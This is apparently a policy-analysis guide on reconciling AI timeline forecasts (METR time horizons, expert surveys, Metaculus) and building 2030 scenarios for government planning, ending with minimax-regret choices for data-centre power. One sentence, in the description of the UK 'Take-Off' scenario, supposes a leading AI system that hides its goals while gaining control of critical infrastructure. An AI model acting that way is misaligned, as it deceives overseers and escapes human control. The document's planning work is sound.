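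In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Knowing the technology well doesn't make researchers good forecasters. Sarma and colleagues mention evidence, from a limited set of past predictions, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they make the prediction.

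The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts, which makes it easier to see whether opinions have changed. It also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier questions. A panel's median can hide how far apart its members are. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less.

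Anyone can submit a forecast on the platform Metaculus and revise it at any time, so its forecasts can reflect news sooner than an annual survey can. Its median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has to define each question so that somebody can later settle it. Sarma and colleagues think this narrows what is being forecast and probably makes the dates earlier than those from surveys.

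The AI Futures Project combines trend data with a model and its members' judgement. For its original model, the project assumed a time horizon at which AI could replace programmers, then estimated the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed to reach it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon that is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how long the gain in speed takes to double (the gain is 0.5 if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast) and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

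Judgement can move such a forecast a long way. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. As Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had impressed him. The lower requirement saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate.

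In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a more demanding milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the best human researchers without AI.

### What the dates refer to

| Source | Target | Latest figure | Date of figure | Condition |
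|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of software task that AI completes half the time | Doubles every 88.6 to 196.5 days | January 2026 | The trend continues |
| Epoch AI | Best score on an index of benchmarks | Rises about 15 points a year | Data to December 2025 | The trend continues |
| Cotra, as reported by Saks | Transformative AI | Median about 2040 | 2022 | The estimated compute is enough |
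| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50 per cent chance by 2047 | 2023 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 50 per cent chance by 2116 | 2023 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | June 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
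| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 | None in the headline figure |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 | None in the headline figure |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | None in the headline figure |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

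Different definitions explain much of the spread. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two dates don't contradict each other, because an automated coder could arrive in 2028 and AGI in 2050. But the AI Futures forecasters still disagree with the panel about how long the gap will be. They expect a shorter one because they think that automated programming and research speed up whatever comes next.

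The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median 80 per cent chance of that happening. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the date with an even chance overall must be later. This is approximate, because the 80 per cent and the 2050 are medians of different sets of answers, but a planner who used "50 per cent by 2050" would overstate the probability the experts gave.

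The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can matter. It gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by noting that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. Saks regards the two as arguably the same event in different words, and concludes that the answers can't be measuring the world. Slow adoption could account for a few decades, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for all 69 years. Some of the gap is probably due to the wording, so a planner should trust neither date to within a decade.

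Readers can also mistake which statistic a headline quotes. Many readers took *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a detailed scenario of very fast progress, as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The forecasters later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Some differences remain even when projections share the same target. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues thought it likely in 2027. They had brought the date forward by a year or more in less than three months.

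### How the data window moves a projection

Two analysts can both use METR's measurements and still disagree because one looks further back than the other. The horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026 was that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The end of 2027 is 694 days after that date. If the horizon doubles every D days, it will by then have reached

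12 × 2^(694/D) hours.

METR supplies three values of D, one for the whole period since 2019, one for models since 2023 and one for models since 2024.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 140 hours | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 475 hours | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 2,700 hours | January 2027 |

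The slowest trend leaves time for 3.5 doublings and the fastest for 7.8, so the choice of window alone changes the result about twentyfold, from 140 hours (three and a half weeks of full-time work for a person) to 2,700 hours (well over a year). The trends differ much less in their dates, since all three reach 160 hours, about a month of human work, within 13 months of each other. The choice of window therefore matters a great deal to a ministry that has fixed its target year, but it may matter little to one that wants to know when a given capability will arrive.

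Even with the window fixed, the projection is uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which would put the horizon anywhere from about 240 to 1,100 hours. The projection also depends on the selection of tasks. On METR's earlier, smaller task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and the same calculation would give about 220 hours instead of 475.

These results illustrate a method and are too weak to use as forecasts. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 2026 task set, and even 140 hours is almost nine times that. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The doubling times also predate METR's correction of a statistical mistake. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time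 horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less, which should make the fast trends somewhat slower.

All of these horizons are also for a 50 per cent success rate. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors at METR (2025) found that horizons at 80 per cent were about a fifth as long. If that ratio held, the range for the end of 2027 would be about 28 to 550 hours. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says many readers overstate its precision.

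The time-horizon scale itself may also distort projections. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in METR's table, so a trend that starts with it in 2023 includes the easier range, and extending that trend could overstate future growth. However, the leading model's horizon also rose from 60 to 320 minutes between February and November 2025, doubling in a little under four months on average. That comparison rests on two models with wide error margins, but it shows no sign of a sharp slowdown above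 30 minutes.

Which window to use depends on why progress sped up, so statistics alone can't settle it. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its own index to April 2024, and a smaller one of 40 per cent in METR's data to October 2024. It notes that both roughly coincide with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A planner who thinks the faster pace is permanent should use the recent window. But *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

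In November METR released a new version of its plot, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Planners should replace the January doubling times when they repeat the calculation, but they will still have to choose a window.

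### The disagreements that remain

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether developers can reach AGI by giving present methods more compute and data, how fast capabilities will improve once AI can do much of the research, and how quickly the economy will absorb what AI can do.

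Whether forecasters find an extrapolation credible depends largely on what they believe about present methods. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s because more compute has kept producing better models. Others think AGI will require new ideas. Those who think the missing ideas are modest tend to expect it in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits tend to expect it in the 2050s or later. Two forecasters can therefore accept all of METR's data and still extrapolate from it differently. Sarma and colleagues think the most useful evidence would come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If models trained at that scale still failed at unfamiliar problems, the case for new methods would be stronger, even if the models did well on benchmarks.

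Whether AI speeds up AI research is the question with the most new evidence. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That would be five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress on quantitative measures running at only 65 per cent, later 75 per cent, of the scenario's pace.

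The estimate deserves some weight because METR saw data that outsiders normally don't. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so nobody else can check it. METR also acknowledges that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. The estimate could also be too low if automation speeds up more of the research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

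The result also depends on which models an analyst counts. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that if only publicly released models are counted, one could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Adding unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A government that relies on public benchmarks may therefore notice an acceleration late. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities inside a laboratory needs the internal data, while a planner estimating electricity demand in 2030 can probably wait for the public models.

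Some experts think that limits on hardware, data or ideas would hold progress back for a decade or more even after AI could do all the research. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032, though AI-generated text may partly replace it. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect that growth to slow. METR, however, saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. The conclusion also covers a short period for a ministry planning for 2030.

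People who agree on all the points above can still disagree about how quickly AI will be adopted. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics" who may expect very capable AI soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later, because of regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms. They mention a trial in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is a better reason for caution, because many claims about the usefulness of AI rest on what users report.

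More recent evidence suggests that AI does worse on ordinary work than on tidy tasks. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on real use inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies. By his account, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR had predicted.

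Naam's argument and METR's study of Anthropic may both be right despite their apparent conflict, because they concern different companies and different kinds of work. Systems could be improving twice as fast on problems with checkable answers while improving slowly on messy projects. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures, so his evidence can't refute METR's estimate. It does support the Government Office for Science's caution about applying time horizons to other kinds of work. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

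New evidence won't settle all of these disagreements. Those about acceleration would be easier to settle if companies disclosed how much of their AI research is done by AI. Those about adoption are harder, because the weak economic effects so far are consistent with a technology that will never matter much or one whose benefits come after years of reorganisation, as electricity's did.

### Weighing and recording projections

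Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that planners commonly use by their robustness, meaning how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a date. They rate trends in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as high. They rate the continuation of scaling laws (the regular relationships between compute, data and model performance) as medium, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as low.

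The ranking is awkward for governments because the most robust signals concern inputs and direction, while most decisions depend on a date or an estimate of economic effects. It helps compute policy more than deployment policy, since trends in compute and investment bear directly on the demand for power. The rating for the shift towards earlier dates also seems too high. Forecasters read the same papers and react to the same product launches, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared networks and incentives can lead to correlated errors. When METR published its study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its dates within days. Treating the study and the new forecast as separate pieces of evidence would mean counting much of the same evidence twice.

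A planner can guard against most of these mistakes by recording the details of each projection before comparing any of them. For Kokotajlo's April forecast, the target is an automated coder at a leading AI company, the statistic is a median, and the date is mid-2028. The record should also include the date the forecast was made, because he has revised it since. The entry for method would list METR's horizons, a doubling time of about four months, and a personal judgement about how long a horizon is enough. Conditions should have a separate entry, especially where a forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, since a government may be considering one. The record should also name the funder and anyone who could withhold or edit the data, as Anthropic could with METR's study.

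The next step is to convert the projections to a common quantity where possible. For a decision about 2030, the most useful quantity is usually the probability that a stated capability will exist by then. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030, which a planner can compare with another forecast of transformative AI for the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 isn't enough to work out a probability for 2030, so the planner should ask for the full distribution rather than guess. Converting a doubling time to a date requires choosing a starting value and a target horizon, and those choices should be recorded too.

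Averaging makes sense only for forecasts of the same thing under the same conditions. The midpoint between an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 is 2039, which isn't a forecast of either. Averaging can mislead even when the target is the same. The mean of 140, 475 and 2,700 hours is about 1,100, but averaging on a logarithmic scale, which suits exponential growth better, gives about 565. Neither average follows from anyone's view of why progress sped up in 2024 or whether it will last. It is better to report the three results separately, each with its assumption, so that later readers can drop any whose assumption has failed.

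## Building a small set of scenarios

A planner who has recorded three projections of capability, each with its assumption, has the beginnings of three scenarios. However, an energy ministry also needs to know how many organisations will use AI, whether developers can get enough chips and how other governments will behave. Three levels for each of these four factors, including capability, give 81 possible futures, which is too many to plan for. Most of the work of building scenarios is reducing these to about five while keeping the futures that would change a decision.

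### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science first did this for AI in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts. It began by choosing five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both very important and highly uncertain: capability, access to models, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

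The office then tested every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations whose parts didn't fit together, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office turned each into a full narrative.

The consistency test removed futures that seemed incoherent. The experts then voted to narrow the remaining 13 to five, dropping eight that were coherent but that they found less useful. If 2030 turns out like one of those eight, the experts will have considered that future and left it out. A department with an unusual problem would do well to ask for the full shortlist of 13.

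The consistency test comes from morphological analysis, a technique for working out how the possible states of several factors can combine. Suppose the energy ministry uses three factors with two outcomes each, which gives eight combinations. It then checks whether each pair of outcomes could hold together in 2030.

| | Narrow adoption | Wide adoption | Scarce chips | Plentiful chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
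| **Slow progress** | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| **Fast progress** | possible | possible | rejected | possible |
| **Narrow adoption** | – | – | possible | possible |
| **Wide adoption** | – | – | rejected | possible |

The ministry rules out fast progress with scarce chips because it believes progress depends on ever larger training runs. It rules out wide adoption with scarce chips because running the systems takes chips too. Each of these pairs occurs in two of the eight combinations, and one combination contains both pairs, so three are ruled out and five remain.

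| Progress | Adoption | Chips | Power demand in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Narrow | Scarce | 4 GW |
| Slow | Narrow | Plentiful | 4 GW |
| Slow | Wide | Plentiful | 6 GW |
| Fast | Narrow | Plentiful | 12 GW, at a few training sites |
| Fast | Wide | Plentiful | 12 GW, at hundreds of sites |

The ministry can merge the two 4 GW futures, since it would make the same decision in both. It should keep both 12 GW futures because they need different power lines.

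Judging pairs saves work only when there are many factors or many levels. Five factors with two levels each have 40 pairs, which is more than the 32 full combinations. Six factors with five levels each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs, which a group of experts could judge in a few days.

Checking factors in pairs can also miss a contradiction among three. Cheap electricity may be compatible with fast progress or with wide adoption, but not with both, because together they use too much power for electricity to stay cheap. Rejecting any combination also depends on a belief about the world that could be wrong. If researchers found a way to train good models on far fewer chips, fast progress with scarce chips would become possible, and the ministry would have no scenario for it.

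### The 2026 set

For its June 2026 edition, the office kept the method but made worker displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, and updated the extremes that mark the ends of its 1-to-5 scoring scales. It rewrote the 2023 scenarios using new evidence, expert workshops and peer review, merged two of them and added one for balance. It does not describe a second vote.

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress has slowed, matches most humans at most cognitive tasks if it has continued, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them if it has taken off. In the table, high scores for security and cooperation are good, but a high score for displacement means that many people have lost their jobs.

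| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, not the 3 in its narrative.)

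In Slow Burn, AI companies lose much of their market value in 2028, and most organisations give AI systems little autonomy. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best proprietary ones, so businesses and criminals both adopt AI cheaply. In Augmented Growth, people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms, although demand for AI exceeds what the power grid and data centres can supply. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market, unemployment in Britain rises to recession levels and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI automates its own development, and the leading system hides its goals while it gains control of critical infrastructure.

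Two scenarios have a capability score of 1 and two have a 3, so a department can hold capability fixed at either level and see what the other factors change. It can't do this at the top of the scale, because only Take-Off scores a 5, and it also has the worst possible scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails in Take-Off, the department won't know whether very capable AI, misaligned AI or the arms race caused the failure.

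Because the office assumes no UK government intervention, departments can add their own policies and compare the results. Augmented Growth doesn't quite keep to this assumption. In it, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have agreed safety standards for the most capable systems. If a department used this scenario to estimate the benefit of joining such an agreement, its baseline would already include some of that benefit.

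### Two other designs

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, varies AI capability and leaves out politics almost entirely. It describes four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and assigns no probabilities to them. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and had a larger group of experts review the drafts.

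The paper rates each trajectory on nine scales, from language to robotic intelligence, where 5 is roughly human level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, the scores are the same in 2030. If it continues, six scores reach 4, while those for social interaction and the two physical skills reach 3. If it accelerates, all scores except those for the physical skills reach 5. Each trajectory also has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as "Forgetful AI", in which systems reason and create well but can't reliably learn anything after training.

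For each trajectory, Hobbs and colleagues list evidence on both sides. In favour of continued progress, they cite estimates that power, chips and data will allow training runs to keep growing at their current rate until about 2030. They also note that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In favour of a slowdown, they note that users did not prefer GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model, to an updated version of GPT-4o, which is probably much smaller. They add that training models to reason may work poorly outside mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

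They conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios. The experts mostly expected something between slowed and continued progress, but all of them considered a wide range plausible. This gives a planner little help in narrowing the range, which runs from systems like those of 2025 to systems better than people at nearly everything.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, gave politics much more weight. It listed 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and most independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. One was whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold, and another was whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG removed unsuitable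 combinations, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised the resulting narratives with a panel of 20 experts.

CFG's explanation of what it removed is useful because it shows that a "consistency" check involves several kinds of judgement. Some combinations contradict themselves. One developer can't be a year ahead of all its rivals while the United States is less than a year ahead of China, unless that developer is an international one. Other rejections are forecasts. CFG considered an arms race unrealistic before AI can automate AI research, but one of its tests for an arms race is that two governments each spend $10 billion on outpacing the other, and they could surely do that well before then. CFG also left out scenarios in which powerful models can be downloaded but aren't misused on a large scale. It accepted that this could happen but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers.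 A reader who sees only the finished set might conclude that such models always lead to large-scale misuse.

The finished set has five storylines (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with alternative endings. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but some of the experts thought a long stand-off was just as plausible, so it wrote both endings. Because CFG tells each story year by year and several share their early years, a planner can see which event separates one future from another. CFG also estimates how fast the largest training run grows in each storyline. The rate ranges from 2.5-fold a year at first in Plateau, where growth fades soonest, to 3.5-fold in Take-off. An energy planner could use these figures to estimate power demand. The UK narratives have no comparable figures.

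### What the bounds mean

On the UK scales, 1 and 5 are the lowest and highest outcomes that the Government Office for Science considers plausible for 2030, given the situation in 2026. Even a 1 for capability means AI systems substantially better than those of 2026. They write nearly all code and complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days, though people still have to step in occasionally. A 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. Each edition's scales start from the situation at the time, so a 1 in the 2023 edition doesn't mean the same as a 1 in 2026.

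With this floor, all five scenarios would overstate AI's capability in 2030 if it stopped improving in 2026. The office points out that developers could still get more out of existing systems by building them into better products, which makes a complete standstill unlikely. But a ministry that wants to know whether its new data centres could stand empty may prefer to test a lower floor, even an unlikely one.

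The OECD paper does include a scenario in which progress stalls, and its lower limit shows how quickly a bound can go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the time horizon for software tasks would level off at twice its 2025 value, or about 4 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. In February 2026, the month the paper came out, METR's figure for the leading models reached about 12 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks, so not all of the difference is progress, but 4 hours was already too low to use as the lower limit for 2030.

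Bounds are easier to defend when they depend on something that changes slowly. Epoch AI has estimated the largest training run that power, chips and data would allow by 2030, and CFG uses the result, about 10^29 arithmetic operations, as a ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues, using the same analysis, say such a run would take 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4 and might draw about 6 GW. All US data centres together drew about 20 GW at the time of the estimate.

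An estimate like this can limit a scenario even though it doesn't show how capable the resulting system would be or whether anyone would pay for it. Anyone who writes a scenario with a training run 100 times larger in 2030 would have to explain where the electricity came from. The estimate can also set an earliest date for a capability. If a capability needed 10^31 operations, the estimate would imply that it won't arrive by 2030, but it could still arrive in 2032 or 2050. This date is uncertain because nobody knows how much compute a given capability needs, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount.

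Hobbs and colleagues set their other bounds by varying a trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months. On the slower path, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and on the faster path, each takes 10 per cent less time. These small percentages have large effects. Starting from 2 hours in October 2025, the slower path reaches about 50 hours by mid-2030 and the faster one about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. The doublings on the faster path take 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … months, a sum that approaches 70, so the horizon would become infinite in 2031. The paper sensibly avoids printing such numbers by reporting anything above a month as "more than a month", but readers then can't tell how extreme the assumption is.

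### Do the central cases match the trend?

Both official sets of scenarios include one in which progress "continues", and many readers will use it as their central forecast. A planner can check whether that scenario does continue the measured trend.

In the UK's version, AI systems complete tasks that could take an experienced person a month (about 160 hours) or longer. The office itself reports a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would double 8.4 times in the 1,790 days from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 that month to the end of 2030, reaching about 4,000 hours. METR's slowest measured trend is slightly faster and gives about 6,600 hours, over three years of full-time work. These figures are 25 to 40 times longer than a month of work, although "or longer" technically covers them.

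The OECD's version has a similar discrepancy on one page. The text describes professional tasks that take a person roughly a month, while the extrapolation beside it gives 24 days for software. A horizon that starts at 2 hours and doubles every seven months would reach about 510 hours by mid-2030, which is 21 days of 24 hours or 64 eight-hour working days. The paper's "24 days" therefore only makes sense as 24-hour days, which amount to more than three months of working time.

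Higher reliability could justify much of the difference. The extrapolated horizons are for a 50 per cent success rate, but in the UK's account errors have become rare enough for people to trust the systems. METR's curve of success against task length has the form

odds of success = (H / L)^k,

where L is the length of the task, H is the 50 per cent horizon and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's staff found that horizons at 80 per cent, where the odds are 4 to 1, were about a fifth as long as at 50 per cent. This means that 4 = 5^k, so k is about 0.86. The same formula then gives the horizon at any other success rate.

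| Success rate | Odds | Horizon at the end of 2030, doubling every 7 months | Horizon at the end of 2030, METR's slowest trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4,000 hours | 6,600 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 800 hours | 1,300 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 130 hours | 220 hours |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 20 hours | 30 hours |

At a 95 per cent success rate, the horizon is close to a month on either trend. The UK's central case is therefore a fair continuation of the slow trend if the office assumed roughly that success rate, but the office doesn't state one. The calculation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far outside the range where METR has good data, so it shows only that the choice of success rate could explain the gap.

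The breadth of the tasks is a less convincing explanation than it seems. METR's measurements are mostly of software work, whereas the UK's central case has AI doing most of what a remote worker does. This difference mattered a great deal in 2025. Judging by the OECD's figures, leading systems could then handle software tasks of about 2 hours but web-navigation tasks of only about 2 minutes. But web navigation has been improving much faster, and if both trends continue to mid-2030, the OECD puts software tasks at 24 days and web-navigation tasks at 14. Breadth would still matter for work that is hard to measure, such as negotiating or deciding what a project should achieve. METR's November 2026 trials with open-ended tasks suggest that AI is much weaker at such work, but nobody has a trend for it that a planner could extrapolate.

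Progress may also slow before 2030. In the UK's central case, shortages of compute and good data are already reducing the returns from automated AI research, so "continued" progress includes some slowing.

None of this reconciles the central case with the faster trends. If METR's doubling time since 2023, about 131 days, held until the end of 2030, the time horizon would be about 158,000 hours at 50 per cent reliability and about 760 hours, nearly five months of work, at 99 per cent. Such a long extrapolation deserves little trust. Still, a planner should read "progress continues" as the long-run trend combined with either a high reliability requirement or some slowing. Someone who expects the pace since 2023 to last would place 2030 between the UK's central case and Take-Off, and the set has no scenario there.

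### Choices for the builder

Any scenario that the builder drops might have changed someone's plan, but users can keep only a few in mind. CFG limited itself to about ten narratives for this reason, and Hobbs and colleagues kept four main trajectories and moved the complications into short variants. Users may then cut the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI as given, so it adapted only three of the UK's five scenarios and dropped the two in which progress slows. A builder can make such cuts less likely by checking that each scenario would lead at least some users to a different decision, and by saying which scenarios mark the limits of the range.

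An odd number of scenarios encourages readers to treat the middle one as the forecast, as Charles Goodhart warned about the Bank of England's scenarios. The UK set has five narratives in no obvious order, but it also has three capability trajectories, and the middle one has the reassuring label "continued". An even number makes it harder to pick a central case but doesn't prevent it. The OECD's four trajectories have no middle one, but readers can still settle on the inner two, where the experts' expectations also lay. Since readers will choose one anyway, it would be more useful to state which scenario is closest to the measured trend, and to give the success rate and period used to measure that trend.

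Builders also have to decide whether to describe capability alone or combine it with politics and economics. Scenarios of capability alone are easier to check against measurements, and many departments can use them with their own assumptions about adoption. The German appliedAI Institute takes this approach, describing three speeds of technical progress over 36 months, and says that these are not full scenarios. But a minister can't test much against capability alone, because power demand also depends on adoption, and a rule about releasing models depends on what other countries allow. The Government Office for Science offers both, with its three capability trajectories printed separately in an annex for departments that want to build their own scenarios around them.

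The office states in its glossary that the axes of a scenario set should be independent, but its evidence annex lists links between nearly all of them. For example, more capable systems tend to get more use, and they tend to be less secure because safety measures lag behind. Ignoring these links would fill the set with unlikely futures. But enforcing them too strictly would make all the factors rise and fall together, so the scenarios would differ only in degree. One factor could also have opposite effects on another. The office suggests that powerful AI could start an arms race or frighten governments into cooperating, so neither combination should be rejected.

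The safest test is to drop combinations that break a necessary link between factors, but to consider keeping those that break only a tendency if overlooking them would do serious harm. By this test, the UK set has two gaps. The office concedes that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for example if access is restricted or the law gets in the way, but none of its scenarios combines the two. It also has no scenario in which progress slows but nearly everyone uses AI. The closest, Open Frontier, scores only 3 for adoption. The second gap may be the more serious one for an energy ministry, because wide use can raise electricity demand even when the models are mediocre.

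## Testing compute plans against the scenarios

The energy ministry has to decide how much data-centre power capacity to approve for 2030. Its scenarios put demand at 4, 6 or 12 GW. Each idle gigawatt costs 1 unit and each missing gigawatt costs 5. When the advisers gave probabilities for the three outcomes, the ministry could pick the plan with the lowest average cost. If they now refuse to give probabilities, it can still work out how much more each plan could cost than the best plan for the demand that occurs.

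### Regret and the minimax rule

A plan's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and that of the best plan for that scenario. If the ministry builds 6 GW and demand reaches 12 GW, the missing 6 GW cost 30. The example counts only the costs of idle and missing capacity, so building 12 GW would have cost nothing, and the regret is 30. Under the minimax-regret rule, the ministry chooses the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

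| Capacity built | Regret if demand is 4 GW | Regret if demand is 6 GW | Regret if demand is 12 GW | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 GW | 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 GW | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 10.7 GW | 6.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

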